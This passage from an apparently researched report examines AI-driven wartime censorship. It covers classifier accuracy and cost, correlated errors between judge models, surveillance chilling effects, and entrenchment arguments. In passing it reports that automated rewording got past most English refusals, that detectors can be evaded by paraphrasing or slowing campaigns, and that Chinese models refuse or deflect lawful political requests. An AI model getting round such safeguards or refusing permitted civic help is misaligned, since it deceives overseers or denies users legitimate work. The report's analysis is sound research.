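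No program combined high precision with high recall. GPT-5.1 caught most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging many harmless ones. Among the half per cent of tweets that the classifiers scored highest, 38 per cent were merely offensive, with swearing or insults but no attack on a protected group. Other false positives quoted hateful language without endorsing it. A wartime filter would probably have the same trouble with posts that describe a leak in order to complain about it.

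Results were especially poor in non-European languages. Tonneau and colleagues scored each classifier from 0 to 1 on how well it ranked hateful tweets above the rest. The best one scored 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English, 0.08 in Arabic and 0.02 in Turkish. About 1,000 moderators could prevent most exposure to hate in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many, partly because there were more tweets to check. A government that set one threshold for every language would make far more mistakes in some than in others.

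The rankings were still a good way to decide what a person should read next, though much too imprecise for automatic deletion. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 per cent of scores.

Moderation models score higher on easier tests. According to *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025), they averaged 0.92 out of 1 on a set of machine-written examples, using a measure that combines precision and recall. Four such models scored between 0.53 and 0.66 on hateful tweets with subtler language. *HateDay* (2024), an earlier paper on the one-day Twitter sample, concluded that the usual academic tests largely overestimate performance on real posts.

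*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports accuracies of about 78 to 81 per cent for large open models on a hate-speech test. Giving the models different personas barely changed average accuracy (one model went from 80.8 to 81.3 per cent), but errors could still have shifted from one group's posts to another's.

### State secrets and coded language

*Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) used 16,000 American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks to test whether models could identify which were restricted. Officials had marked each cable's sensitivity when they wrote it. The best model, an older language model called BERT, was right 89 per cent of the time.

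A simpler program, which only weighs the words in a document, scored 99 per cent on the raw cables. Its accuracy fell to 86 per cent after the researchers removed leftover markings, such as an "(S)" at the start of a secret paragraph. The higher score had mostly measured whether the program could spot these labels, which a soldier's careless post would not contain. The markings also reflect what officials chose to restrict, which is not the same as what would help an enemy.

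Redaction is closer to what a censor does. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, asked models which of 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House papers officials could withhold as internal deliberation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash found 81 per cent of the sentences that qualified, and 55 per cent of those it flagged were correct. A small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, found 46 per cent with a plain question, 80 per cent when given reasoning steps and examples of earlier mistakes, and 40 per cent when several copies of it voted. With the same text and model, the choice of method could therefore double the share it found.

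The small model ran on a single graphics card, so a government could read secret or intercepted text on its own machines, and no AI company would be able to refuse.

*Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) found that language models catch far more rare, coded posts than fixed word lists, which left out even some obvious terms. Language models could likewise catch a leaker who writes "the big pipe" instead of "launcher". The paper warns that the method could lead to surveillance of individuals, and that nobody can tell from posts alone whether a person uses opioids, since a post may be entirely false. Wartime posts, such as one reporting a launcher behind a school, may also be false.

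*xList-Hate* (2026) summarises earlier work that found different models often disagree markedly about whether to flag the same content. Two agencies that gave identical instructions to different models would therefore flag different people.

### The price of reading everything

If a country's people publish 100 million posts a day, averaging 60 tokens each (the word pieces that language models process and companies charge for), a model would process 6 billion tokens a day to read them all. That would cost $600 a day at $0.10 per million tokens.

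This sum leaves out the instructions, which a model may have to read again with every post. Tonneau and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 instructions of about 160 words, or roughly 200 tokens, which raises the total to about 260 tokens per post. Prices in December 2026 vary greatly between small and large models, so the table covers a hundredfold range.

| Price per million tokens | Posts alone, per day | Posts and instructions, per day |
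|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $600 | $2,600 |
| $1 | $6,000 | $26,000 |
| $10 | $60,000 | $260,000 |

The model's answers add to the cost, slightly if it returns a single digit and considerably if it writes out its reasoning first.

Human moderators are far more expensive than language models. Tonneau and colleagues assume that a moderator checks 100 short posts an hour and, in English, earns 20 dollars an hour. At that rate, reading 100 million posts a day would take a million hours of work, or 125,000 people on eight-hour shifts, and cost 20 million dollars. Even the most expensive case in the table costs little more than 1 per cent of that. At the pace of the American mail censors of the Second World War, the job would take a million people, about 70 times as many as their office ever employed.

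Money therefore no longer prevents a government from having every public post read. The expensive part is checking what the software flags.

### A million false alarms

If 1,000 of 100 million daily posts were real leaks, a system that caught 95 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other posts would find 950 leaks and raise about a million false alarms. Fewer than one flag in a thousand would be right, even though the system would classify 99 per cent of all posts correctly. Checking the flags would take about 1,250 people and cost about 200,000 dollars a day.

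The assumed error rate may be too low. Judging by its precision and recall on the diplomatic cables, BERT wrongly flagged about 8 per cent of the unrestricted ones, which would mean 8 million false alarms a day at this scale.

A sensible censor would search more narrowly. Suppose the system reads only the 50,000 posts that come from one city in the hour after a strike, and 500 of them reveal where the missile landed. With the same error rates, it catches 475 of those and wrongly flags 495 others, so nearly half its flags are right. The software is no more accurate, but leaks are much more common in what it reads. Officials therefore also have a reason to concentrate on districts or communities they already suspect, whose members would then bear most of the mistakes.

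### Why a second check helps less than it should

One remedy is to run every flagged post through a second model. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, the remaining flags would be about 900 leaks and 10,000 false alarms, which 14 people could check.

In practice, models' errors are correlated, because posts that fool one model tend to fool others. A joke about a missile launcher, a line from a war film or an old photograph with a new caption looks like a leak to any program with access only to the post.

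Studies have measured how much shared errors reduce the value of using several language models as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten models judge the same material and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. (A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 that they always coincide.) By a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of judges and r the correlation, the ten models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than independent votes would have been, and it did not meaningfully beat the best single model.

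The same correlation, r, can be used in the leak example. If each check wrongly flags a share p of harmless posts, both wrongly flag a share of p² + r × p × (1 − p). With p at 1 per cent and r at 0.21, that is about 0.22 per cent.

| System | Leaks caught | False alarms | People needed to check the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 950 | 1,000,000 | 1,250 |
| Two checks, independent errors | about 900 | 10,000 | 14 |
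| Two checks, errors correlated at 0.21 | about 910 | 218,000 | about 270 |

The second check still removes more than three-quarters of the false alarms, but it leaves over twenty times as many as in the independent case. The 0.21 comes from models judging material other than leaks, so the last row is an illustration, not a forecast.

A ministry that bought the two best models on the market and used one to check the other could still get a poor second opinion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. Hossain and colleagues also found stronger dependence among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

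In one arrangement in the redaction study, one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled a sentence, a second saw that label and gave its own, and a third broke any tie. Precision rose from 55 to 56 per cent, and recall fell from 81 to 79 per cent. If the three copies had made independent errors, majority voting would have raised precision to about 68 per cent and recall to about 90.

### Automatic removal and human review

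With automatic removal, the single check would delete a million lawful posts a day. The two correlated checks would delete 218,000 a day, or about 240 for each leak they stopped. Most of the people affected would not know that a model had mistaken them for leakers.

Unlike a second model reading the same post, a human reviewer can look up facts outside it, such as whether the army has already announced the strike or whether the photograph is two years old. That makes the reviewer's errors more independent of the model's. But someone who checks 100 posts an hour has 36 seconds for each, and when only one flag in a thousand is real, the reviewer could easily stop looking carefully. People also disagree with one another. The native speakers who labelled tweets for Tonneau and colleagues reached 0.50 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the researchers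 assumed three reviewers per tweet in their cost model.

Speed is the best argument for automatic action. A video that helps an enemy correct its aim does its damage within minutes, before a reviewer sees it. A government could have software hide flagged posts for a few hours, then release them unless a person decided otherwise. A false alarm would then mean a delay for its author, much like the waiting times that Ukrainian journalists accepted, though at a million posts a day even short delays would disrupt the news.

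### Refusing to answer

A chatbot can withhold information by never generating the text, which leaves nothing to delete. Refusals are harder for researchers to find and count than deleted posts, because only the person who asked sees a refusal.

The most careful test of this kind of control concerns China. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 216 political requests, all for help with lawful and peaceful activities such as organising a petition or writing a critical guide. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

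| Developers of the models | Refused about China | Refused about a foreign democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese (four models) | 86% | 24% |
| American (four models) | 23% | 0% |

The Chinese model Kimi provided a detailed plan when asked to help organise a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user to official channels when asked about Chinese cities. Only the names changed between the requests, so general caution cannot explain the difference.

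The Chinese-developed models also refused 60 per cent of requests to organise people, compared with 33 per cent of requests to express an opinion. Even when the aim was to mobilise people in support of the government, they refused 54 per cent of requests. Human censors in China have followed a similar pattern, tolerating much criticism while suppressing posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective, and refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. They could distinguish the two kinds of request. When the researchers asked three of them only to classify the requests, they correctly labelled 95 per cent of the critical ones as not mobilising.

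In Chinese, the models deflected in 23 per cent of their political answers, against 2 per cent in English, either sending users to official channels or giving vague, heavily qualified help. An audit that counted only outright refusals would have missed much of this. On a separate set of requests for help with authoritarian projects, automated rewording got past about three-quarters of the English refusals.

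Liu and colleagues do not claim that Chinese regulation caused the pattern. Chinese and American models also differ in training text, design and company policy. A broader comparison of political requests with other harmful ones found no clear difference between the two groups of models, and the estimated gap disappeared when the researchers left out two permissive American models. Comparing versions of the same request provides much stronger evidence than comparing countries.

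A model can also answer a question but slant the reply. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that the text used to train models includes state-controlled media, and that exposure to it can make a model's answers more favourable to the institutions and leaders that media promotes.

Evidence on democracies is limited. The American models refused none of the requests about democracies, so the test found no sign that they shield democratic governments from scrutiny by their own citizens. But the requests concerned ordinary politics, not missile damage or troop losses. No published test appears to have found a chatbot withholding wartime information on a democratic government's instructions. Researchers could easily adapt the method by asking about strikes on air bases in two warring countries and changing only the names.

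### Chatbots and sanctioned outlets

Tests in Europe have looked at the opposite failure, in which chatbots pass on material that governments have banned. In *Talking points*, an ISD investigation, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Of 300 responses, 18 per cent cited sources attributed to the Russian state, many of them under EU sanctions.

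The chatbots cited Russian sources in response to 11 per cent of neutral questions, 18 per cent of leading questions and 24 per cent of requests for material to support a pro-Russian claim. The language of the question made little difference. ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources, while Gemini cited the fewest and sometimes declined to answer loaded questions. In three languages ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had republished, so a ban on RT's own web addresses would not have prevented the citation.

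In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots repeated false claims. Working from Britain and Switzerland, they entered 13 prompts based on Kremlin disinformation into four chatbots, several times each, and collected 416 responses. Only 5 per cent supported the false claim, and 8 per cent referred to the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, though a reference does not necessarily mean endorsement. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had earlier reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33 per cent of answers. Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as false.

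When the same prompt was repeated, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot and Grok-2 gave conflicting answers on whether they supported the claim about 3 to 4 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 17 per cent of the time. Asking a chatbot a question only once is therefore a weak way to audit it.

Alyukov and colleagues found little evidence that Russia floods the web with text to influence chatbots, as some people suspect. Nearly all the chatbots' references to the Pravda network came in reply to narrow questions on which reliable outlets had published almost nothing, gaps the researchers call data voids. The study used only 13 prompts, so it could not settle the matter. If this explanation is right, a government that keeps credible reports of a strike out of its own press creates a data void that a chatbot may fill with the enemy's account.

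It is unclear how EU sanctions apply to a chatbot that quotes a banned outlet, and Maristany de las Casas asked the European Commission to clarify this. He also recommended that companies exclude Russian state sources or label them clearly. Exclusion would probably work better than the patchy blocking by internet providers, because a company can remove an outlet from every answer its chatbot gives. It would also be harder to notice than a page that fails to load, whereas a label would let readers judge the source.

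### From a test to a war

A test with fixed conditions doesn't capture how people in a war adapt. *TeleTwin* (2026) simulates Telegram discussion during a crisis and adds influence campaigns written by language models. It scores detectors on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A program that checks for identical text scored 1 against copied posts, but did no better than chance once each channel paraphrased the message. A program that checks for simultaneous posting scored at least 0.95 when the channels posted within five minutes of each other, and at most 0.54 when they spread their posts over six hours. Comparing the meaning of posts worked perfectly against channels that pushed the message four times a day, but campaigns could defeat it by slowing down, and leakers and spies can change their habits just as easily.

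A wartime secret is also harder to define than an insult. Whether a photograph of a damaged substation helps an enemy depends on what the enemy already knows, which the post doesn't show. Many of the most important posts are videos, but the hate-speech, redaction and cable tests all used text. When officials widen the list of forbidden subjects, as Ukraine did in November 2026, test scores based on the old list no longer apply.

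A government could test its own system by having people label a random sample of posts, as Tonneau and colleagues did. But if 1 post in 100,000 is a leak, reviewers would have to read about 10 million posts to find 100 leaks, which would cost about 2 million dollars. Checking only the posts that the model scored highly would be much cheaper, but it would miss the leaks that the model failed to recognise.

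## How people respond to surveillance and wartime restrictions

A government that reads every post may deter people from speaking even if it deletes nothing, but this effect is hard to prove. In 1972 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the army's gathering of information about civilians because the people suing had shown only that they felt inhibited. In 2013 it dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance on similar grounds. Edward Snowden's disclosures that June let researchers look for a chilling effect by comparing people's behavior before and after.

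### Reading about car bombs on Wikipedia

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, used a list of terrorism keywords with which the Department of Homeland Security monitored social media to select 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as car bombs, al-Qaeda and Hamas. He counted the articles' monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. Using an interrupted time series, he fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, then checked whether the level or slope had changed.

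Views of the 48 articles fell by about a third, but two wars between Israel and Hamas distorted the figures. The Hamas article normally drew about 72,000 views a month, but it drew 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, during the wars. Without that article, the drop was about 24 per cent, and views went from rising by 41,000 a month to falling by 26,000 a month. The July 2014 surge came a year after Snowden's disclosures, so many people still looked up an armed group in the news despite any fear they felt.

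Penney also took the 30 articles that independent raters found most sensitive and compared them with other groups.

| Articles | Fall in June 2013 | Fall after correcting for month-to-month similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 30 most sensitive terrorism articles | 26% | 25% |
| 23 on security agencies | 19% | 7% |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% | not given |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | not given |

Reading of the terrorism articles fell by 7 to 18 percentage points relative to the security-agency articles, depending on the correction. (Penney describes the uncorrected 19 per cent fall as statistically insignificant in his text but marks it as significant in his appendix.) The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 may also have increased reading about terrorism just before the disclosures, which would exaggerate the drop. Reading of the infrastructure articles hardly changed, so an article's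 subject does seem to have mattered, but how much is much less certain.

### Searches that sound risky

Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, examined 282 Google search terms in the United States and ten of its trading partners through 2013. The terms came from the Homeland Security list, a group asked to think of embarrassing searches, and Google's list of the year's most popular searches. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated how likely one term was to get someone into trouble with the government or a friend.

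Searches for the terms that sounded most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10 per cent after the disclosures. The fall was larger in the United States than elsewhere. Searches for terms likely to cause trouble with a friend fell abroad but not in the United States. Marthews and Tucker found no change when they repeated the analysis as if the disclosures had come in June 2012, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely.

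The study's estimates changed between drafts. The 2014 version put the American fall at about 5 per cent, according to Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. StatsChat (2014), a statistics blog, noticed that other categories of search had fallen by a similar amount, which weakens the evidence that fear of the government caused the drop. Google also publishes relative figures instead of counts, so a term's score can fall because people are searching more for other things. StatsChat also pointed out, in the study's favour, that the United States does not have enough terrorists to explain the drop, so any real effect must have come mostly from innocent people.

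*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* found that Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance had little lasting effect on Americans' privacy behaviour online. It followed American web users from May 2013 to January 2014, mainly through Microsoft's Bing search engine. Searches on privacy topics showed no significant change in the short or long run. Views of Wikipedia's article on surveillance rose by 75 per cent but returned to normal by the fifth week. Use of Tor, software that hides a person's location and browsing, rose by at most 10 per cent, and only for a few weeks. The press kept writing about surveillance, but the birth of Prince George that July attracted far more searches than the NSA did.

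The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different behaviour. Not looking up car bombs takes much less effort than installing Tor or reading a privacy policy.

### Reminding people that someone is watching

Traffic figures cannot show why any one person stayed away from a page, but experiments can come closer because participants are randomly assigned to be reminded of surveillance or not.

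In January 2015 the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 American adults an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes on Islamic State in Iraq. Before seeing it, 121 of them had read a warning, repeated three times during the survey, that the NSA monitors citizens' online activities. Everyone then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to comment on the post, share it, like it or write their own.

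The warning had no detectable effect by itself, and it did not make people who disagreed with the majority noticeably quieter. Stoycheff found an effect only after also accounting for whether people thought such surveillance was justified. Among those who did, the warning made people less willing to speak if they believed most Americans disagreed with them. Because 121 people received the warning, that result rests on a few dozen people in each combination of views. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest general effect, since a difference of less than about three-quarters of a point could easily have been chance.

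Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, studied a much larger sample of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. A reminder that the government could see online activity reduced answers to sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. The effect was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 among those who did not. Telling people that encryption protected their answers made no difference. Kazakhstan's government has killed protesters and jailed critics, so its citizens have more to fear than most people in a democracy. The effect was still small, but a short reminder adds little for people who already assume the state is listening.

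Most experiments measure people's responses at a single moment. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues prompted 827 German-speaking Swiss internet users 19 times over six weeks in 2023. Each prompt randomly did or did not include an account of companies or states collecting people's data. After reading such an account, people felt less comfortable searching for information, giving opinions and disclosing personal details online. But people who had read more of these accounts were not reliably less comfortable than people who had read fewer.

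That may mean the discomfort passes rather than builds up, which would be good news in a long war. Or the test may have been too weak to show a buildup, since random assignment gave most participants similar totals. People can also feel uneasy and still post, so comfort alone doesn't show how they will behave.

### Studies that found little or no silence

Several of the earlier studies that Festic and colleagues summarise found no clear chilling effect. In one experiment, 500 Austrian students, most of them women, learned about data collection, but their behaviour did not change significantly. After Germany required platforms to remove hate speech more quickly, researchers compared more than seven million comments on ten Facebook pages. Pages deleted slightly more comments for two months, but people did not write fewer comments or change their tone.

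A survey of 504 people in Hong Kong, conducted before and after the national security law took effect, found that the law had no direct effect on expression. Opponents of the law were more afraid, managed their privacy more carefully and then engaged more in politics on Facebook. Fear can therefore affect how people speak as well as whether they speak.

When people do fall silent, social pressure is another possible explanation. Pew Research Center found that 86 per cent of Americans would discuss the Snowden story in person. Of the remaining 14 per cent, almost none would post about it on social media. At work, people were about three times more likely to join a conversation about it if they thought their colleagues agreed with them. Warnings about social pressure do not always silence people either. When Morales and Samahita (2025) told Americans about the backlash that posts can attract,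 the silencing effects were weak and statistically insignificant.

### When the watcher is a machine

Schlund and Zitek (2024) compared monitoring by people with monitoring by algorithms in four experiments with between 107 and 814 participants each (*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*). Participants recalled being monitored, thought up ideas while a person or an algorithm evaluated them, or imagined working in a call centre. Under algorithmic monitoring, they generally felt less free, criticised the monitoring more and came up with worse ideas. They also said they were more likely to resist. Describing the algorithm as a way to help workers improve, rather than to judge them, reduced this resistance.

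The experiments concerned workplaces, where people can complain or leave. If the results carried over to a wartime state, people would probably object more to automated monitoring than to human monitoring, at least when they knew about it. The Hong Kong survey found more engagement among people who feared the law, so fear does not necessarily lead to silence.

*The Risks of the Observer Effect from Being Watched by AI* (Tech Policy Press) reports that some participants who knew their social media use was being monitored posted less and expressed fewer emotions, but gives no numbers. In an essay described in Citizen Lab's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026), Jon Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier predict that mass surveillance by AI will suffocate the foundations of democratic societies unless governments choose differently. None of these experiments told people in a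 democracy at war that their government's AI was reading their messages.

### Whether people want the restrictions

Americans' support for surveillance depends heavily on whom the question names. In a 2015 Pew poll, more than 80 per cent accepted surveillance of terrorism suspects, but only 40 per cent thought it justified against ordinary citizens. Software that scans everyone to find suspects fits both descriptions, so a government and its critics could each find a majority for their position with an accurately worded question.

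Approval can also fall quickly. Marthews and Tucker cite Pew polls in which half of Americans approved of the newly disclosed programmes in July 2013 and 44 per cent disapproved. By January 2014, 53 per cent disapproved. More disclosures had come out in between, so people may have been reacting to new facts rather than tiring of the programmes.

None of these questions made people choose between a stated loss of liberty and a stated gain in safety. Stoycheff, for instance, asked whether people agreed that the government needs to monitor citizens online "to keep the country safe", which assumes that monitoring works. On a seven-point scale, agreement with this and two similar statements averaged 4.3, just above the midpoint. People might answer differently if the question also gave the number of false alarms.

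Ukraine offers a rough test of whether support for wartime restrictions fades as a war goes on. Trust in the telethon, the pooled television news, roughly halved between May 2022 and February 2024, so the continuing danger from the invasion was not enough to sustain it. But the first poll came three months into the invasion, when Ukrainians had rallied behind their institutions, and two polls are too few to tell whether trust fell steadily or collapsed after a particular event. Lower trust in the telethon also doesn't necessarily mean lower support for restrictions, since a viewer could find it dull and one-sided and still want the army to ban filming of air-defence launches.

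The media critic Oren Persico thinks the Israeli public would accept harsher censorship. This is one observer's impression, and a poll could test it by asking separately about censoring reports on launch sites, damaged homes and events in Gaza, since people who want launch sites kept secret may not want the rest hidden.

### Polling people who fear being watched

Surveillance also affects the polls that measure support for it. Suppose 500 people in a sample of 1,000 favour a censorship law and 500 oppose it. If a fifth of the opponents refuse to answer, the published result is 56 per cent in favour. The distortion is larger if they pretend to agree instead. Karpa's result suggests that promising confidentiality may not help. In a war, pollsters also struggle to reach soldiers, refugees and people under occupation.

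A list experiment can protect respondents by measuring support for a sensitive view without anyone having to reveal their own. The pollster gives half the sample three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "The government censors too much." People say only how many they agree with. If the averages are 1.5 and 1.9, about 40 per cent agree with the sensitive statement. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question. With 1,000 people in each half and typical variation in the answers, the margin of error is nearly nine percentage points, compared with about two if all 2,000 were asked directly.

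### How support can delay an ending

Public support gives a wartime restriction some legitimacy. If most citizens know what a rule covers and want the army to hide the positions of its launchers, a government that does so is carrying out their wishes. But legislators also risk less by renewing a popular power than by ending it, so support can keep a restriction in force after its military purpose has weakened, even if no one in government planned this.

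The majority also suffers little harm if the monitoring is aimed at a minority. In the 2015 Pew figures, people were much more willing to approve of surveillance when it was aimed at someone else. A national poll could find 70 per cent support for a system whose mistakes almost entirely affect the other 30 per cent.

Silence can make support for wartime restrictions look larger than it is. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this a spiral of silence, in which people who think they are in the minority speak less, making their view seem rarer and discouraging others who share it. Stoycheff's small experiment suggests that surveillance may strengthen this process among people who accept surveillance as necessary. Such people may come to doubt a particular restriction as a war drags on, and their earlier support would make them persuasive critics, but they may also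 be the least likely to voice their doubts.

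## Arguments about entrenchment and concentrated epistemic power

The argument that AI could make wartime information control permanent has five steps:

1. Censorship used to need thousands of people, who could refuse to do the work and who went home after the war.
2. Software can now do most of that work.
3. The end of a war therefore no longer ends the system by itself.
4. Whoever runs the software knows far more about the public than the public knows about them, and can shape what it learns.
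5. That advantage helps them keep the power.

Two works from 2025 make similar arguments about government as a whole. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI able to replace soldiers and officials would remove that check. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how citizens could lose influence more slowly, without anyone plotting it. Governments look after citizens partly because they depend on their work, taxes and obedience, and they would depend on citizens less as AI took over the work. Both arguments assume AI much more capable than a filter for missile videos, whereas the argument about censorship requires only software that can read and sort messages, which already exists.

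### Could the censors refuse?

Needing many people to enforce conformity is no protection if those people are eager to do it, as they were in the United States in 1917. The American Protective League, a volunteer group that worked with the Justice Department's approval, enrolled about 250,000 people to report on neighbours they thought disloyal. In September 1918 its members helped round up suspected draft dodgers in New York.

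The Justice Department did end the volunteers' work early in 1919, though, and their victims were mostly socialists, pacifists and German speakers, who were unpopular. This suggests a narrower version of the first step of the argument. A government that needs a quarter of a million helpers can't easily turn them against the majority they come from, but it can turn them against a minority, whereas software would let it watch the majority as well.

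The best-documented refusals came from senior officials. Byron Price turned down the army's and the FBI's blanket requests for intercepted mail, James Comey would not certify part of the NSA's programme in 2004, and Israel's attorney general declined to investigate journalists in 2025. A government that replaced every mail examiner with software would still have a chief censor, an attorney general and judges. This evidence suggests that losing the junior staff would weaken the check on government less than the argument implies.

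But junior people can also tell the public what they have seen. Edward Snowden was a contractor, and his disclosures did more to expose American surveillance than any refusal by his superiors. When there are fewer staff, fewer people are in a position to make such disclosures.

### How much work the software takes over

Reading now takes far less labour. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, list the reduction in labour among the main things AI adds to surveillance. They compared six systems: number-plate cameras in the United States, face-recognition vans in Britain, a Dutch system for checking welfare claims, the Israeli army's Lavender, and policing platforms in China and Russia. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, although they had expected these features to differ significantly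 between the two.

Their six systems show that democracies can run software of this kind, but not how often they do. None of the six censors news. Their sample includes only systems with enough public documentation in English, so it probably leaves out the most secret ones.

Software still makes mistakes, and when real leaks are rare, a government needs many people to check the posts it flags. The government could avoid hiring them by letting the software delete posts without review, but it would then also remove lawful posts by its own supporters and could expect complaints. So the second step holds for reading posts but only partly for judging them.

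Human review can also be nominal. Reviewers who approve whatever the software proposes must still be paid but add little judgement. Sania and colleagues found that the people operating such systems often complied poorly with the procedures meant to give humans control. They call an accountability process without real enforcement a "symbolic safeguard".

The best argument for using AI here is that it could make censorship milder. Price's office had no practical way to hold back a few thousand letters for three hours and then release them. A modern filter could delay flagged posts from one city after a strike and release them the same evening, without banning people from filming damage or punishing them.

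AI censorship is hard to keep narrow. Labour costs once limited how much a censor covered as well as how long the office lasted. Under Price, each new forbidden subject gave examiners more to look for and slowed them down. With a language model, an official can add "or the progress of repairs" to the instructions without slowing the review. The purposes of France's intelligence algorithms multiplied similarly after 2015, though each addition needed a vote in Parliament.

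### Why the system might not stop

The historical evidence for the third step is mixed. Britain's D-Notice committee has outlasted every war since 1912 without any software, while the NSA gave up its automated but expensive telephone-records system. Low cost seems to matter more than automation in determining whether a system lasts. An ordinary budget review can end an agency the size of Byron Price's Office of Censorship, but reviewers are much less likely to notice a software subscription.

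Two invented countries, Arden and Bray, illustrate the difference. Both are fighting the same war under the same law, which lets the government withhold posts that reveal where missiles landed and expires when the war ends. People in each country publish ten million messages a day. Arden employs 10,000 censors who spend thirty seconds on each message, which covers nearly all of them. In Bray, a language model screens every message and flags one in a hundred, and about 100 people check the flagged messages.

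At 20 dollars an hour, Arden's censors cost 1.6 million dollars a day, or about 584 million a year. Bray's 100 checkers cost 16,000 dollars a day. Reading the messages, at 260 tokens each and one dollar per million tokens, adds 2,600 dollars a day. Bray spends about 6.8 million dollars a year in total, roughly a ninetieth of what Arden spends.

When peace comes the law lapses in both countries on the same day, and each has a list of things to undo.

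| Task at the end of the war | Arden, with 10,000 censors | Bray, with software |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Dismiss or redeploy 10,000 people | Find other work for 100 |
| Access to messages | Close the reading rooms | Cut the live feeds from platforms and telecom companies |
| Stored records | Destroy or seal files and watch lists | Delete messages, scores and lists, with every backup and the supplier's copies |
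| What the system learned | Nothing, since the censors take their memories home | Delete or retrain any classifier that learned from the messages |
| Selection rules | Withdraw the handbook | Delete the instructions and restore old thresholds, including any that platforms changed on request |
| Outside help | End leases and interpreters' contracts | End the supplier's contract and check that its access has stopped |
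| Work needed to start again | Months of hiring and training | Reconnecting the feeds, perhaps in an afternoon |

Arden's list looks worse on the first day because 10,000 people lose their jobs. Those people will lobby to keep them, and a ministry that large can justify itself by finding new enemies. Bray has no such workforce, although its supplier has the same motive and may lobby more effectively. Software therefore removes the self-interest of a large office, which helps entrench information control, but it also removes the expense of that office, which gives governments a reason to end it.

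If nobody acts, Arden's treasury will keep paying 1.6 million dollars a day for work that has lost its legal basis, and someone will ask why. In Bray, the feed can stay connected for years because no one remembers to cut it. The last row of the table matters most to a later government. The United States took fourteen months to bring its censorship office to full strength in 1943. A new president in Arden who wanted to watch the opposition would face a similar delay, and the newspapers would be able to see the work under way.

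The two countries also differ in how likely abuse is to come out. Suppose officials misuse the system against a political party, every worker sees it, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling a journalist. Somebody in Arden almost certainly talks, while the chance in Bray is about 10 per cent. This calculation overstates Arden's advantage, since a censor there who sees under a thousand messages a day may notice no pattern, while one engineer in Bray can see the whole system, as Snowden could.

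Bray's advantage is its logs. Software can record every message it flagged, the score, the instructions in force and the name of whoever approved the result, more completely than 10,000 tired people could. Such a record might have identified whoever leaked Vivien Kellems's letters in 1944. But logs help only when someone outside the system reads them. The NSA also had records of its alert list, and the secret court still relied on a false description of it for almost three years.

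### Knowing more than the public

The fourth step of the argument is about epistemic power, which the state gains by reading what people write and by influencing what they read.

In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that the techniques companies use to stop chatbots from explaining how to build a bomb could also make them withhold history or political opinion. A developer can intervene at three stages. It can filter the text from which a model first learns, which takes great expertise and computing power but leaves the model without the missing facts. It can tune the finished model by rewarding some answers and penalising others, which takes fewer resources but changes the model less deeply. Or it can control the model while people are using it, by putting hidden instructions in front of each conversation or running a classifier that blocks certain answers. This last method is the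 easiest to apply and to reverse.

A wartime government in a hurry would choose hidden instructions or a blocking classifier. This matters for entrenchment because a company could remove either within minutes of an armistice, but users would be no more likely to notice the removal than to have noticed the control itself.

The clearest examples of state control come from China. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that its internet regulator requires companies to test a model with 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half the refusals concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. No democracy has such rules, and tests of American models have not found them shielding democratic governments in peacetime. But Ball and Hackemann note that the Trump administration has pressed companies to remove instructions about diversity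 from their models. They also warn that a government could widen a legal category such as "harmful content" by citing national security.

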